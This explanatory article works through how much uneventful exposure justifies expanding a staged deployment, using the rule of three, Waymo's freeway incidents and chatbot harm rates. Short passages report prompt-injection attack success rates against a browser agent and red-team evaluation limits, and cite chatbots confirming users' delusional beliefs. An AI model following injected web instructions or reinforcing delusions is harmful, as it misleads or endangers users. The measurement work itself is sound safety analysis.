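# How much deployment exposure is needed before expanding to the next stage

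## What is being counted, and what decision does it serve?

Staged deployment means releasing a new system to a small part of its eventual use and expanding only if that goes well. Makers of driverless cars start with a few vehicles, software companies with a small share of their servers or customers, and AI developers with a limited group of testers. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, describe the practice as a feedback loop in which some initial confidence permits a little operation, and safe operation adds confidence, which permits more. The hard part is knowing how much confidence a given amount of uneventful use should add, and they warn that intuition is a poor guide.

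Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, expanded its American freeway service in stages and later paused it. For more than a year it gave freeway rides only to employees and their guests, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. In November 2025 it began offering them to a growing number of public riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that a year later, freeway service covered five of the company's 13 operating areas.

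Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide in May 2026 after trouble at construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred the driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, and that Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere but continued its city service. At each step, Waymo or the state had to decide whether to expand the service, hold it where it was, or withdraw it.

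*Exposure* is the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, in a stated unit such as miles, requests or users. An *event* is one occurrence of the harm being counted, and the *event rate* is the expected number of events per unit of exposure. A *stage* is a period of deployment with a fixed limit on who, where or how many, such as Waymo's year of employee and guest rides. A *gate* is the evidence requirement a system must meet before the next stage begins.

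Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025) justified the move to public riders with "millions of miles" of freeway driving, backed by testing and operational preparation. The announcement described exposure but named no event, event rate or threshold, so an outsider could not tell from it what result would have stopped Waymo from admitting public riders.

### Choosing the event and the unit

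Waymo told Sataua that the recent freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they add nothing to a count of injuries. A count of cars entering closed work zones would include three from a single day. Waymo also calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Even if correct, this figure is little evidence about freeway work zones, because it counts a different event and is not a tally of freeway miles. Bishop and colleagues note that safety assessors would usually prefer to count potential accidents, but often have reliable records only of serious ones. A team should choose which event to count before the stage begins, because afterwards there will nearly always be some definition under which the record looks clean.

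The unit of exposure matters just as much. For a car, an assessor might count trips, miles or kilometres, and the conversion between them is fairly stable. For a chatbot, the choice of unit can reverse the conclusion. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages, or roughly 11 per person per day. The researchers measured one of the outcomes, emotional dependence on the chatbot, with a questionnaire for each person.

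Suppose a company ran a trial of this size and no participant became severely dependent. The next section shows that when no event occurs in n exposures, the true event rate could still be as high as about 3/n. That limit is 3/300,000, or one in 100,000, if we count messages, and 3/981, or about one in 330, if we count people. Only the second figure is valid here, because dependence builds up within a person over many exchanges. One participant's 300 messages are therefore not 300 separate chances to observe it.

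Real usage data show the same gap. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, but 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. These signs do not establish that the chatbot caused harm. A deployment would meet a 0.05% limit on both measures if the team counted messages, and exceed it on both if the team counted users. Some risks cannot be counted from single messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which related requests, spread over separate conversations, look harmless until someone reads them together.

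A percentage can also measure something other than how often a problem occurs in ordinary use. When Anthropic first released a version of its Claude model that acts inside a web browser, in 2025, it limited the pilot to 1,000 users. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported that malicious instructions hidden in web content succeeded in 11.2% of test attacks, after the company had added safeguards. Converting that rate per attack to a rate per user requires knowing how often users meet attacks. If one user in 1,000 met one comparable attack in a month, the rate would be 0.001 × 0.112, or about one successful attack per 9,000 users per month. If every user met one, it would be about one per nine users. The company later opened the tool to all paying customers, and *Claude in Chrome is generally available* again cited results per attack as grounds for the expansion. No attacks succeeded against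 most of the newest models with full safeguards, and 0.3% succeeded against one of them.

Counting events takes judgement too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) works through an invented log for a safety monitor, the software in a driverless car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Each decision by the monitor is one exposure. The log's 50,000 decisions include two needless interventions and two missed dangers, so the failure rate is one in 12,500 if every mistake counts and one in 25,000 if only missed dangers do. Sorting the mistakes is also difficult, because once a car has braked, analysts can't observe what would have happened otherwise and have to reconstruct it.

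Automated detectors add their own errors, particularly when events are rare. If a harm affects one user in 10,000 and a detector is right 99% of the time, then among a million users it will catch 99 of the 100 real cases but also flag 9,999 unharmed users. Human review can remove most of those false alarms, but it cannot detect harm that left no trace. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs. People who regret following a chatbot's guidance may never return to mention it, so the paper treats its counts as a likely lower bound.

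### Two models of rare events

Once a team has fixed the event and the unit, it needs a way to get from a count to a statement about the underlying rate. Two standard models do most of this work. The *binomial model* suits exposure that comes in separate pieces, such as requests or trips. If each of n exposures has the same probability p of producing an event, then

P(k events) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

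This is the number of ways to place k events among n exposures, times the probability of each arrangement. When k = 0, it reduces to (1 − p)^n, the probability that no exposure results in harm.

The *Poisson model* suits exposure that accumulates continuously, such as miles or hours. If events occur at rate λ per unit and the system accumulates T units, the expected number of events is λT, and

P(k events) = e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

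with e ≈ 2.718. The chance of no events is e^(−λT). When events are rare the two models nearly coincide. With a probability of one in 10,000 and 20,000 requests, the expected number of events is two, and both models give a 13.5% chance of seeing none.

Both rest on the same assumptions. One is *independence*, meaning that an event on one exposure does not change the chance of an event on another. Waymo's three cars at a single closure look more like one weakness showing up three times than three independent events. Salako and Muhammad call the assumption "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions by a car's software. Bishop and colleagues consider it tolerable when mishaps are rare, but a flaw shared by a whole fleet is a more serious problem, discussed in a later section.

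The models also assume a *constant rate*. Individual exposures can differ in risk as long as the mix stays the same. In the chatbot trial, average daily use ranged from one minute to almost 28, and Fang and colleagues found higher dependence among heavier users (the trial did not assign people to heavy use, so the direction of cause is unclear). A rate averaged over those participants would mislead a company whose customers mostly resemble the heaviest users. Rates can also change over time. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

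Finally, *future use has to resemble past use*. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a car tested only in summer, whose record is a poor guide to its performance in winter. They add that this problem is especially likely in small stages, because one test vehicle cannot visit all the regions where the later fleet will drive. A later section covers how much of a record still applies after an update or a move.

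### What 95% confidence means, and how a gate can err

Suppose a company would accept one harmful answer per 20,000 requests but considers one per 5,000 dangerous. It requires 15,000 requests with no harmful answer before expanding, and the system passes. At the dangerous rate, it would expect three harmful answers in 15,000 requests, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The company can therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 5,000. One in 5,000 is the *upper bound*, the highest rate that the data do not rule out at the stated confidence level.

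The 95% confidence level means that a system at the dangerous rate would fail this gate 95 times in 100. It is not the probability that this particular system is safe or that the next stage will go well. Suppose 1,000 systems take the test, 900 with the dangerous rate and 100 with the acceptable one. About 45 of the dangerous systems would pass, along with 47 of the acceptable ones, because an acceptable system passes 47% of the time. Nearly half of the systems that passed would therefore be dangerous. If the proportions were reversed, only about 1% would be, even though the test and its confidence level are the same. Calculating the probability that a system is safe also requires an estimate of how likely that was before the test, which Bayesian methods take into account.

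The example also shows the two ways a gate can err, by passing a dangerous system or by holding back a safe one. The table applies the Poisson model to the same two rates under four possible gates.

| Requests in the stage | Events allowed | Dangerous system passes | Acceptable system held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 14% | 39% |
| 15,000 | 0 | 5% | 53% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.2% | 78% |
| 60,000 | up to 6 | 5% | 3% |

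If the gate allows no events, requiring more exposure makes it less likely to pass an unacceptable system but more likely to stop an acceptable one, since even an acceptable system will eventually produce an event. Reducing both errors requires more exposure and a gate that allows some events. Tolerating six rude answers may be reasonable for a better test, but tolerating six deaths would not be, so for severe harms designers usually have to accept gates that stop many acceptable systems.

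Bishop and colleagues describe the resulting dilemma for driverless cars. If the target is one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, a car type that exactly meets it still has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million kilometres. A type ten times worse has a 37% chance of covering the same distance without one. An early accident is a strong reason to stop and investigate, but neither an early accident nor an accident-free start can by itself show which type is on the road.

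### The rate and the next stage

A gate can test whether the event rate is below a target or estimate how likely harm is during the next stage. Discussions of staged release often conflate the two. The likelihood of harm depends on both the rate and the amount of use in the next stage. For a known rate λ and a planned exposure T, the expected number of events is λT and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λT).

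If vehicles have one accident per 100 million kilometres and each drives 10,000 kilometres a month, ten vehicles running for ten months cover a million kilometres, with about a 1% chance of an accident. Ten thousand vehicles running for a year cover 1.2 billion kilometres, with 12 expected accidents. A regulator could reasonably approve the smaller stage and refuse the larger one, even though the accident rate is the same in both.

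Conversation data show a similar contrast. *Who's in Charge?* found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming delusional beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a pilot of 1,000 conversations would have a 53% chance of including at least one such case. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume the paper uses as an illustration, there would be about 76,000 cases daily. Whether 0.076% counts as low therefore depends on the deployment stage.

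Bishop and colleagues treat the second question as the real one and the rate as a step in answering it. This seems right for an early stage, because a team that has no hope yet of proving a rate of one in 100 million may still have good grounds to think that ten cars will go ten months without an accident. They add that the choice of question depends on who is deciding. A public authority or a manufacturer launching a new model may care mostly about whether any accident happens, while someone who pays compensation after each accident cares about how many there are. But the long-run rate still matters when each stage is small, since ten successive stages, each with a 1% chance of an accident, carry a combined chance of nearly 10%.

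## What does a period with no failures prove?

The limit of 3/n used above for the chatbot trial comes from a short calculation. Under the binomial model, the chance of no events in n exposures is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line follows because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. Cook's *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* applies it to proofreading. After 20 pages without a typo, the share of pages with typos could still be as high as 15%, and after 200 it could be as high as 1.5%.

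The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which differs noticeably from the rule of three only in small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the exact bound after 20 clean trials as 13.9%, compared with 15% under the rule. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 as the exact numbers of clean trials needed to bound a failure rate below 0.10, 0.01 and 0.001, compared with 30, 300 and 3,000 under the rule.

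For any other confidence level C, the bound is −ln(1 − C)/n, which is 2.3/n at 90% and 4.6/n at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula of this general kind for small early trials of new treatments, where 95% may not be the right standard. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about 1.5 times as much exposure, whereas a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as much.

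| Event rate to rule out | Clean exposures needed (95%) | Clean exposures needed (99%) | Time to reach 95% at 100,000 exposures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 10 months |
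| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million | 8 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 82 years |

A service with 100,000 requests a day could therefore rule out a failure rate of one in a million within a month, but would need most of a lifetime to rule out one in a billion. The same arithmetic applies to robotaxis, with miles in place of requests, as the next section shows. A constant failure rate is also less plausible over the longer periods in the table. The US military test centre STAT T&E COE (2013) notes that this assumption excludes early failures in new equipment, wear in old equipment, and any improvement over time.

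Sometimes several bounds have to hold at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out that separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence in all of them together. Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure that its chatbot meets a limit in each of ten languages. It can simply split the 5% error allowance equally, giving each language 0.5%. The bound for each language is then −ln(0.005)/n, or about 5.3/n, so ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 5,300 clean requests per language instead of 3,000.

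### A perfect surgical record

Medical authors were discussing the rule by 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods. The usual reference, though, is a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, titled *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) brought the rule to surgeons when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. It examined published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which had reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100. By 3/n, those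 bounds correspond to roughly 750 and 25 operations. A surgeon with 25 operations and no such injuries could not rule out a rate of 12 in 100. The smaller series has the higher bound because it contains less information, not because its patients were in more danger.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The upper bound on its true rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the model would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Many test prompts are also variations on a few templates, so they are not fully independent. As a rough correction, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template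 and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the bound roughly doubles to 1.1%.

Both figures are upper bounds, not estimates of the actual rate. Drug regulation shows what can happen when people treat the bound as an estimate. Some side effects are discovered only after a drug goes on sale, and regulatory guidance has companies assign them a frequency by applying the rule of three to the earlier trials. If those trials tested the drug on 300 people, the side effect would be assigned a frequency of one in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* acknowledges that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

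Three is also not a ceiling on the number of events in the next n exposures. If the rate were 3/n, those exposures would produce three events on average, and more than three about 35% of the time. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, explain the rule by noting, correctly, that three events among the next n patients would be quite possible after none among the first n. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, reject the further claim that three is a reasonable upper limit.

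### What one failure costs

The same reasoning gives the upper bound after an event has occurred. The bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few events. If m is the expected number of events, the chance of seeing at most one under the Poisson model is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which equals 5% when m is about 4.74. The upper bound after one event is therefore 4.74/n. The last column of the table below shows how often a system with a true rate of one in 10,000 would pass each gate.

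| Events allowed | 95% upper bound | Exposures needed to rule out 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a system ten times safer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,300 | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 7,750 | 99% |

One failure raises the exposure needed by 58%. However, a team that planned for 3,000 requests with no failures and then sees one cannot just continue to 4,740 and claim the same confidence. The second chance raises the probability of passing a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit from 5% to about 7.6%. A later section covers tests that allow for checking the data repeatedly.

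The first event also shows that the harm can happen. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook uses a standard weak prior to calculate that, after one event in 100,000 observations, the 95% interval for the event's rate is about 0.1 to 4.7 in 100,000. The lower end is now above zero, and the upper end is only about 50% higher than it would be after no events.

### Safe systems that fail the test

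Let r be the highest event rate a regulator will accept, and suppose the gate requires 3/r exposures with no event. By design, a system with an event rate of exactly r passes 5% of the time. A system ten times safer would expect 0.3 events in that many exposures, so it passes with probability e^(−0.3), or about 74%, and about one in four such systems fail the gate. A system with an event rate of r/2 passes only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system needs an event rate of about r/58.

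Defence testers call the chance of rejecting a good system the *producer's risk* and the chance of accepting a bad one the *consumer's risk* (National Academies, *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, 1999). The rule of three sets the consumer's risk at 5% but doesn't limit the producer's risk. A developer whose system fails the test because of a single event may well be right that the system is safe, and will be under pressure to argue that the event shouldn't count. This is another reason to define what counts as an event beforehand.

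A clean record also does little to distinguish between harm rates that are close together. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and who regards releasing it at the higher rate as 100 times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily. This regulator would need about 9,200 clean prompts before approving the release, roughly three times as many as the rule of three requires.

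### Events that nobody notices

So far n has been the number of exposures in which no event occurred, but in practice a team knows only that it noticed none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly and for how long investigators looked for harm before relying on a report of zero events.

If a team notices only a share d of events, then noticed events occur at a rate of p × d. A clean record bounds that product at 3/n, so the bound on the true rate is

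p ≈ 3/(nd)

If monitoring catches only one event in five, 3,000 requests with no recorded event put the upper bound on the event rate at one in 200 instead of one in 1,000. Restoring the one-in-1,000 bound would take 15,000 requests with no recorded event. A gate that still required only 3,000 would pass a system with a true rate of one in 1,000 55% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The correction requires a value for d, which can't be estimated from a clean record. For tests before release, Kaur recommends using a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and measuring how often the test brings that capability out. Laboratories routinely build such models, Kaur writes, but almost none report the result. For a live service, the team could similarly plant known cases in the traffic and count how many the monitors catch. Even if they caught all 20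 of 20 planted cases, d could still be as low as 86%, by the same exact formula that gave 13.9% above. Planted cases also tend to resemble harms the team has already thought of, so the monitors probably catch a smaller share of unfamiliar ones.

### Is the cautious bound the right number to use?

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that a bound meant to be cautious can mislead the people who use it. The paper was prompted by the case of Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme. The test had previously given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could be as high as 3/13,000. At that rate, and with a disorder that affects one child in 250,000, the chance that Casey was ill is a little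 under 2%. With the paper's average estimate of the rate, one in 14,000, the chance is 5.3%, so the cautious bound on the test's error rate understates the danger to the child.

Most of that difference comes from using an upper bound in a calculation that should use an average. Prior knowledge of the test accounts for little of it. Even a *uniform prior*, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely beforehand, gives an average false-positive rate of about one in 13,000 and a 4.9% chance of illness. This part of the objection seems clearly right whenever a rate is used in a further calculation.

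Comparing two options raises a similar problem. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, describes a hospital that had two serious incidents in about 500 feeding tube insertions, then added a check by a radiologist and had none in 125. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4% for the new procedure, six times the old rate. The paper proposes 0.4/n as a best estimate after zero events, which gives 0.32%, and concludes that the risk fell. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, since 125 insertions would pass without incident 61% of the time at the old rate. Such an estimate may help someone who must choose between two procedures now, but it would be a poor test for expanding to the next stage of a deployment.

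The second part of Winkler and colleagues' objection is that assessors usually know something before the data arrive and should use it. In their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, an established contrast agent for medical scans causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk and which gives a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. This prior is equivalent to having seen 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the 167 patients without reactions gives a mean of 0.042/195, or 0.022%, and a 95% upper bound of 0.11%.

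The new agent's estimated risk is now one-seventh of the old agent's, but if the two were equally risky, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The lower estimate comes largely from the shape of the prior. Before any patient has received the drug, the prior gives about a two-thirds chance that the risk is below one in a million, even though its average matches the old agent's rate. Few doctors who agreed to the average and the 0.75% figure would realise they had also agreed to that two-thirds chance.

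More clean exposure doesn't remove the disagreement either. A uniform prior is equivalent to having seen one reaction in two patients, so after n clean cases it gives an average estimated reaction rate of 1/(n + 2), while the informed prior gives 0.042/(n + 28). For any large n, the first estimate is about 24 times the second. A single reaction would reduce that ratio to about two.

Browne and Eddings (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, defended methods that need no prior. Browne offered the bound 3/(n + 1.7), which stays accurate in samples of only a few cases. Eddings suggested reporting every failure rate that would make the clean record at least 1/k as likely as it would be with a perfect system, where k is typically 8 or 32. The exact 95% bound corresponds to a k of 20. Winkler replied that people usually have to make decisions,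 which require a probability, and that anyone with a small sample is obliged to think hard about the prior. He also recommended showing how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

For a deployment gate, the case for an informed prior is strongest when closely similar systems have a good record and waiting is itself harmful, as it would be if the new contrast agent were safer. The case is weaker when the gate is for a new kind of system, or when the company that wants to expand also chooses the prior. The 3/n bound then has the advantage that nobody can lower it by being optimistic. A later section covers conservative priors, which let a team use earlier evidence without specifying a full prior distribution.

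## How many miles would driverless cars need to prove they are safe?

The best-known use of the rule of three is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to drive before their record alone showed that they were at least as safe as human drivers. At the time, the Google project that later became Waymo had covered about 1.3 million miles, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Americans were driving nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and crashes killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

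Setting the 3/n bound equal to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives n = 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any known at the time, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The fleet would cover 100 × 24 × 365 × 25 = 21.9 million miles a year, so it would take about 12.5 years to reach 275 million.

The minimum is 275 million miles, and many fleets that are safer than human drivers would fail a test of that length. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would average 2.4 deaths over that distance, so it would have only a 9% chance of recording none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed for tests that allow some deaths.

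### Measuring the death rate and comparing it with the human one

Suppose a regulator wants to estimate a fleet's death rate to within 20%. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is 1.96/√x as a share of the estimate. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, a fleet would take 8.8 billion miles to reach 96 deaths, or about 400 years for the 100 cars.

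To plan a test of whether the fleet is better than human drivers, the regulator also has to assume how much better it is. If H is the human death rate and L is the fleet's, the mileage needed is

n = L × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − L)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of approving a fleet that is no better than human drivers to 5%. The 0.842 sets the *power*, which is the probability that the test detects a real improvement, at 80%. For a fleet with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, as Kalra and Paddock assumed, the formula gives about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years. Over that distance, the expected number of deaths is 99 for the fleet and 124 for human drivers. If the improvement were 5%, the test would take 215 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 reduces the requirement for a 20% improvement to 5 billion miles, but a fleet that really was 20% safer would then have only a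 50% chance of passing.

The same calculations give much smaller numbers for injuries and crashes:

| What the record has to show (95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
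| Rate below human drivers', if truly 20% lower (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Each test requires a certain number of events, and reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so testing the injury rate takes about 1/70 of the miles needed to test the death rate. A good injury record suggests that the death rate is low too, but doesn't prove it, because a car could avoid most ordinary collisions and still have a rare fault that kills.

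Kalra and Paddock also point out that safer cars are harder to measure because they produce fewer events. If a fleet had half the human death rate, estimating its rate to within 20% would still require 96 deaths, which would take 17.6 billion miles instead of 8.8 billion. But showing that the fleet is better than human drivers gets easier because the gap is wider. The formula above is unreliable for large improvements, since it uses an approximation suited to 30 or more deaths, but the exact bounds in the previous section still work. A test that allows up to two deaths takes 6.30/H, or about 580 million miles, and a fleet with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers would pass it 87% of the time.

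All these figures assume that the human rate is known and fixed, but the death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and crashes go unreported. Allowing for this uncertainty would require still more miles.

### What Waymo's record establishes

Waymo has now published enough data for some of these comparisons. Its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with fewer in Austin and Atlanta. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77. That is roughly 180 crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected from human drivers over the same distance, which is the 82% reduction mentioned earlier. The count includes every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault.

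For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, Waymo calculates a reduction of 95%, or 55 fewer crashes. That means about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. After three events, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is 7.75, which is 13% of 58, so the true reduction is very likely at least 87% if the benchmark is right. But Waymo relies on police reports to confirm serious injuries and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, and with a count of only three, a few such cases could change the estimate.

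Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Its total is just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, so Waymo would not quite have passed their simplest test even with no deaths.

### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo's crash reductions depend as much on the human crash rate as on its own. To calculate the human rate, the company starts with police crash reports and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways and non-passenger vehicles. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because a collision between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, while a collision with a Waymo car usually involves only one Waymo. Counting this way raises the national rate from 1.9 crashes to 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

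Waymo then adjusts the human benchmark in two ways. About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it raises the human injury rate to include them. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense areas.

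The clearest independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies then had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read each description and kept only the crashes for which they judged a reasonable person would have called the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure, even though the researchers used a different method and did not correct for unreported human crashes.

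The agreement is weaker for individual cities. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Unreported crashes explain only part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of area, since the researchers used the whole urban region and Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. Waymo calculates that its cars have 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while the researchers calculate 76%. The reduction was only 35% when the researchers included crashes without injuries. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human one, though the sample was small.

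The number of miles needed to test for fatal crashes depends heavily on the benchmark. Human drivers in the IIHS data had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 such involvements on average and none 33% of the time, so the absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's study is weak evidence that its rate is lower. But this benchmark is twice the rate Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes instead of people killed. Using it would cut the 580-million-mile test described above to about 290 million miles, close to Waymo's present total. With Kalra and Paddock's rate, Waymo would reach the required mileage around the end of 2027 if it drove four million miles a week.

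Teoh and colleagues caution that a rate below the human average does not by itself make a car "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Critics also point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%, and empty seats affect that measure much less. This is a good answer for the overall result, but it does not show how much of the injury reduction comes from empty cars.

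The human data are also getting old. A benchmark file listed in Waymo (2025) is labeled 2022, so it would miss any later change in human driving. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Fault is less of a concern. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that very few were Waymo's fault. In the clearest case, a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a software error.

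These criticisms could change the size of Waymo's advantage but seem unlikely to remove it for injury crashes on city streets. They matter more for other companies, which generally do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

### The freeway failures of 2026

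Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways because the company says it has driven too few miles on them for a comparison. The most serious recent problem appeared on freeways, five months after the public began riding on them. The first incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, occurred on April 11, 2026, when a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more incidents followed on April 19.

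Waymo restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while it worked on a fix but continued it elsewhere. On May 18, seven of its cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Waymo suspended all freeway driving the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June (NHTSA, 2026). It later resumed freeway rides, and the problem returned in November.

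Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway service an imminent hazard to public safety and concluded that earlier fixes had not stopped "recurrent incursions" into construction zones. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Before lifting the ban, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. A low overall crash rate would not meet these conditions, because they concern particular abilities.

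Miles are a poor unit of exposure for this kind of failure, which can happen only when a car meets a closure. Suppose a pilot covers a million freeway miles without an incident but its cars meet only 50 closures. The upper bound is 3 incidents per million miles and 3/50, or 6%, per closure. If cars in the wider service then meet 1,000 closures, the pilot's result is still consistent with an expected 60 incidents. Even this is optimistic, because the incidents were not independent. At least 12 of the spring incidents happened on two days.

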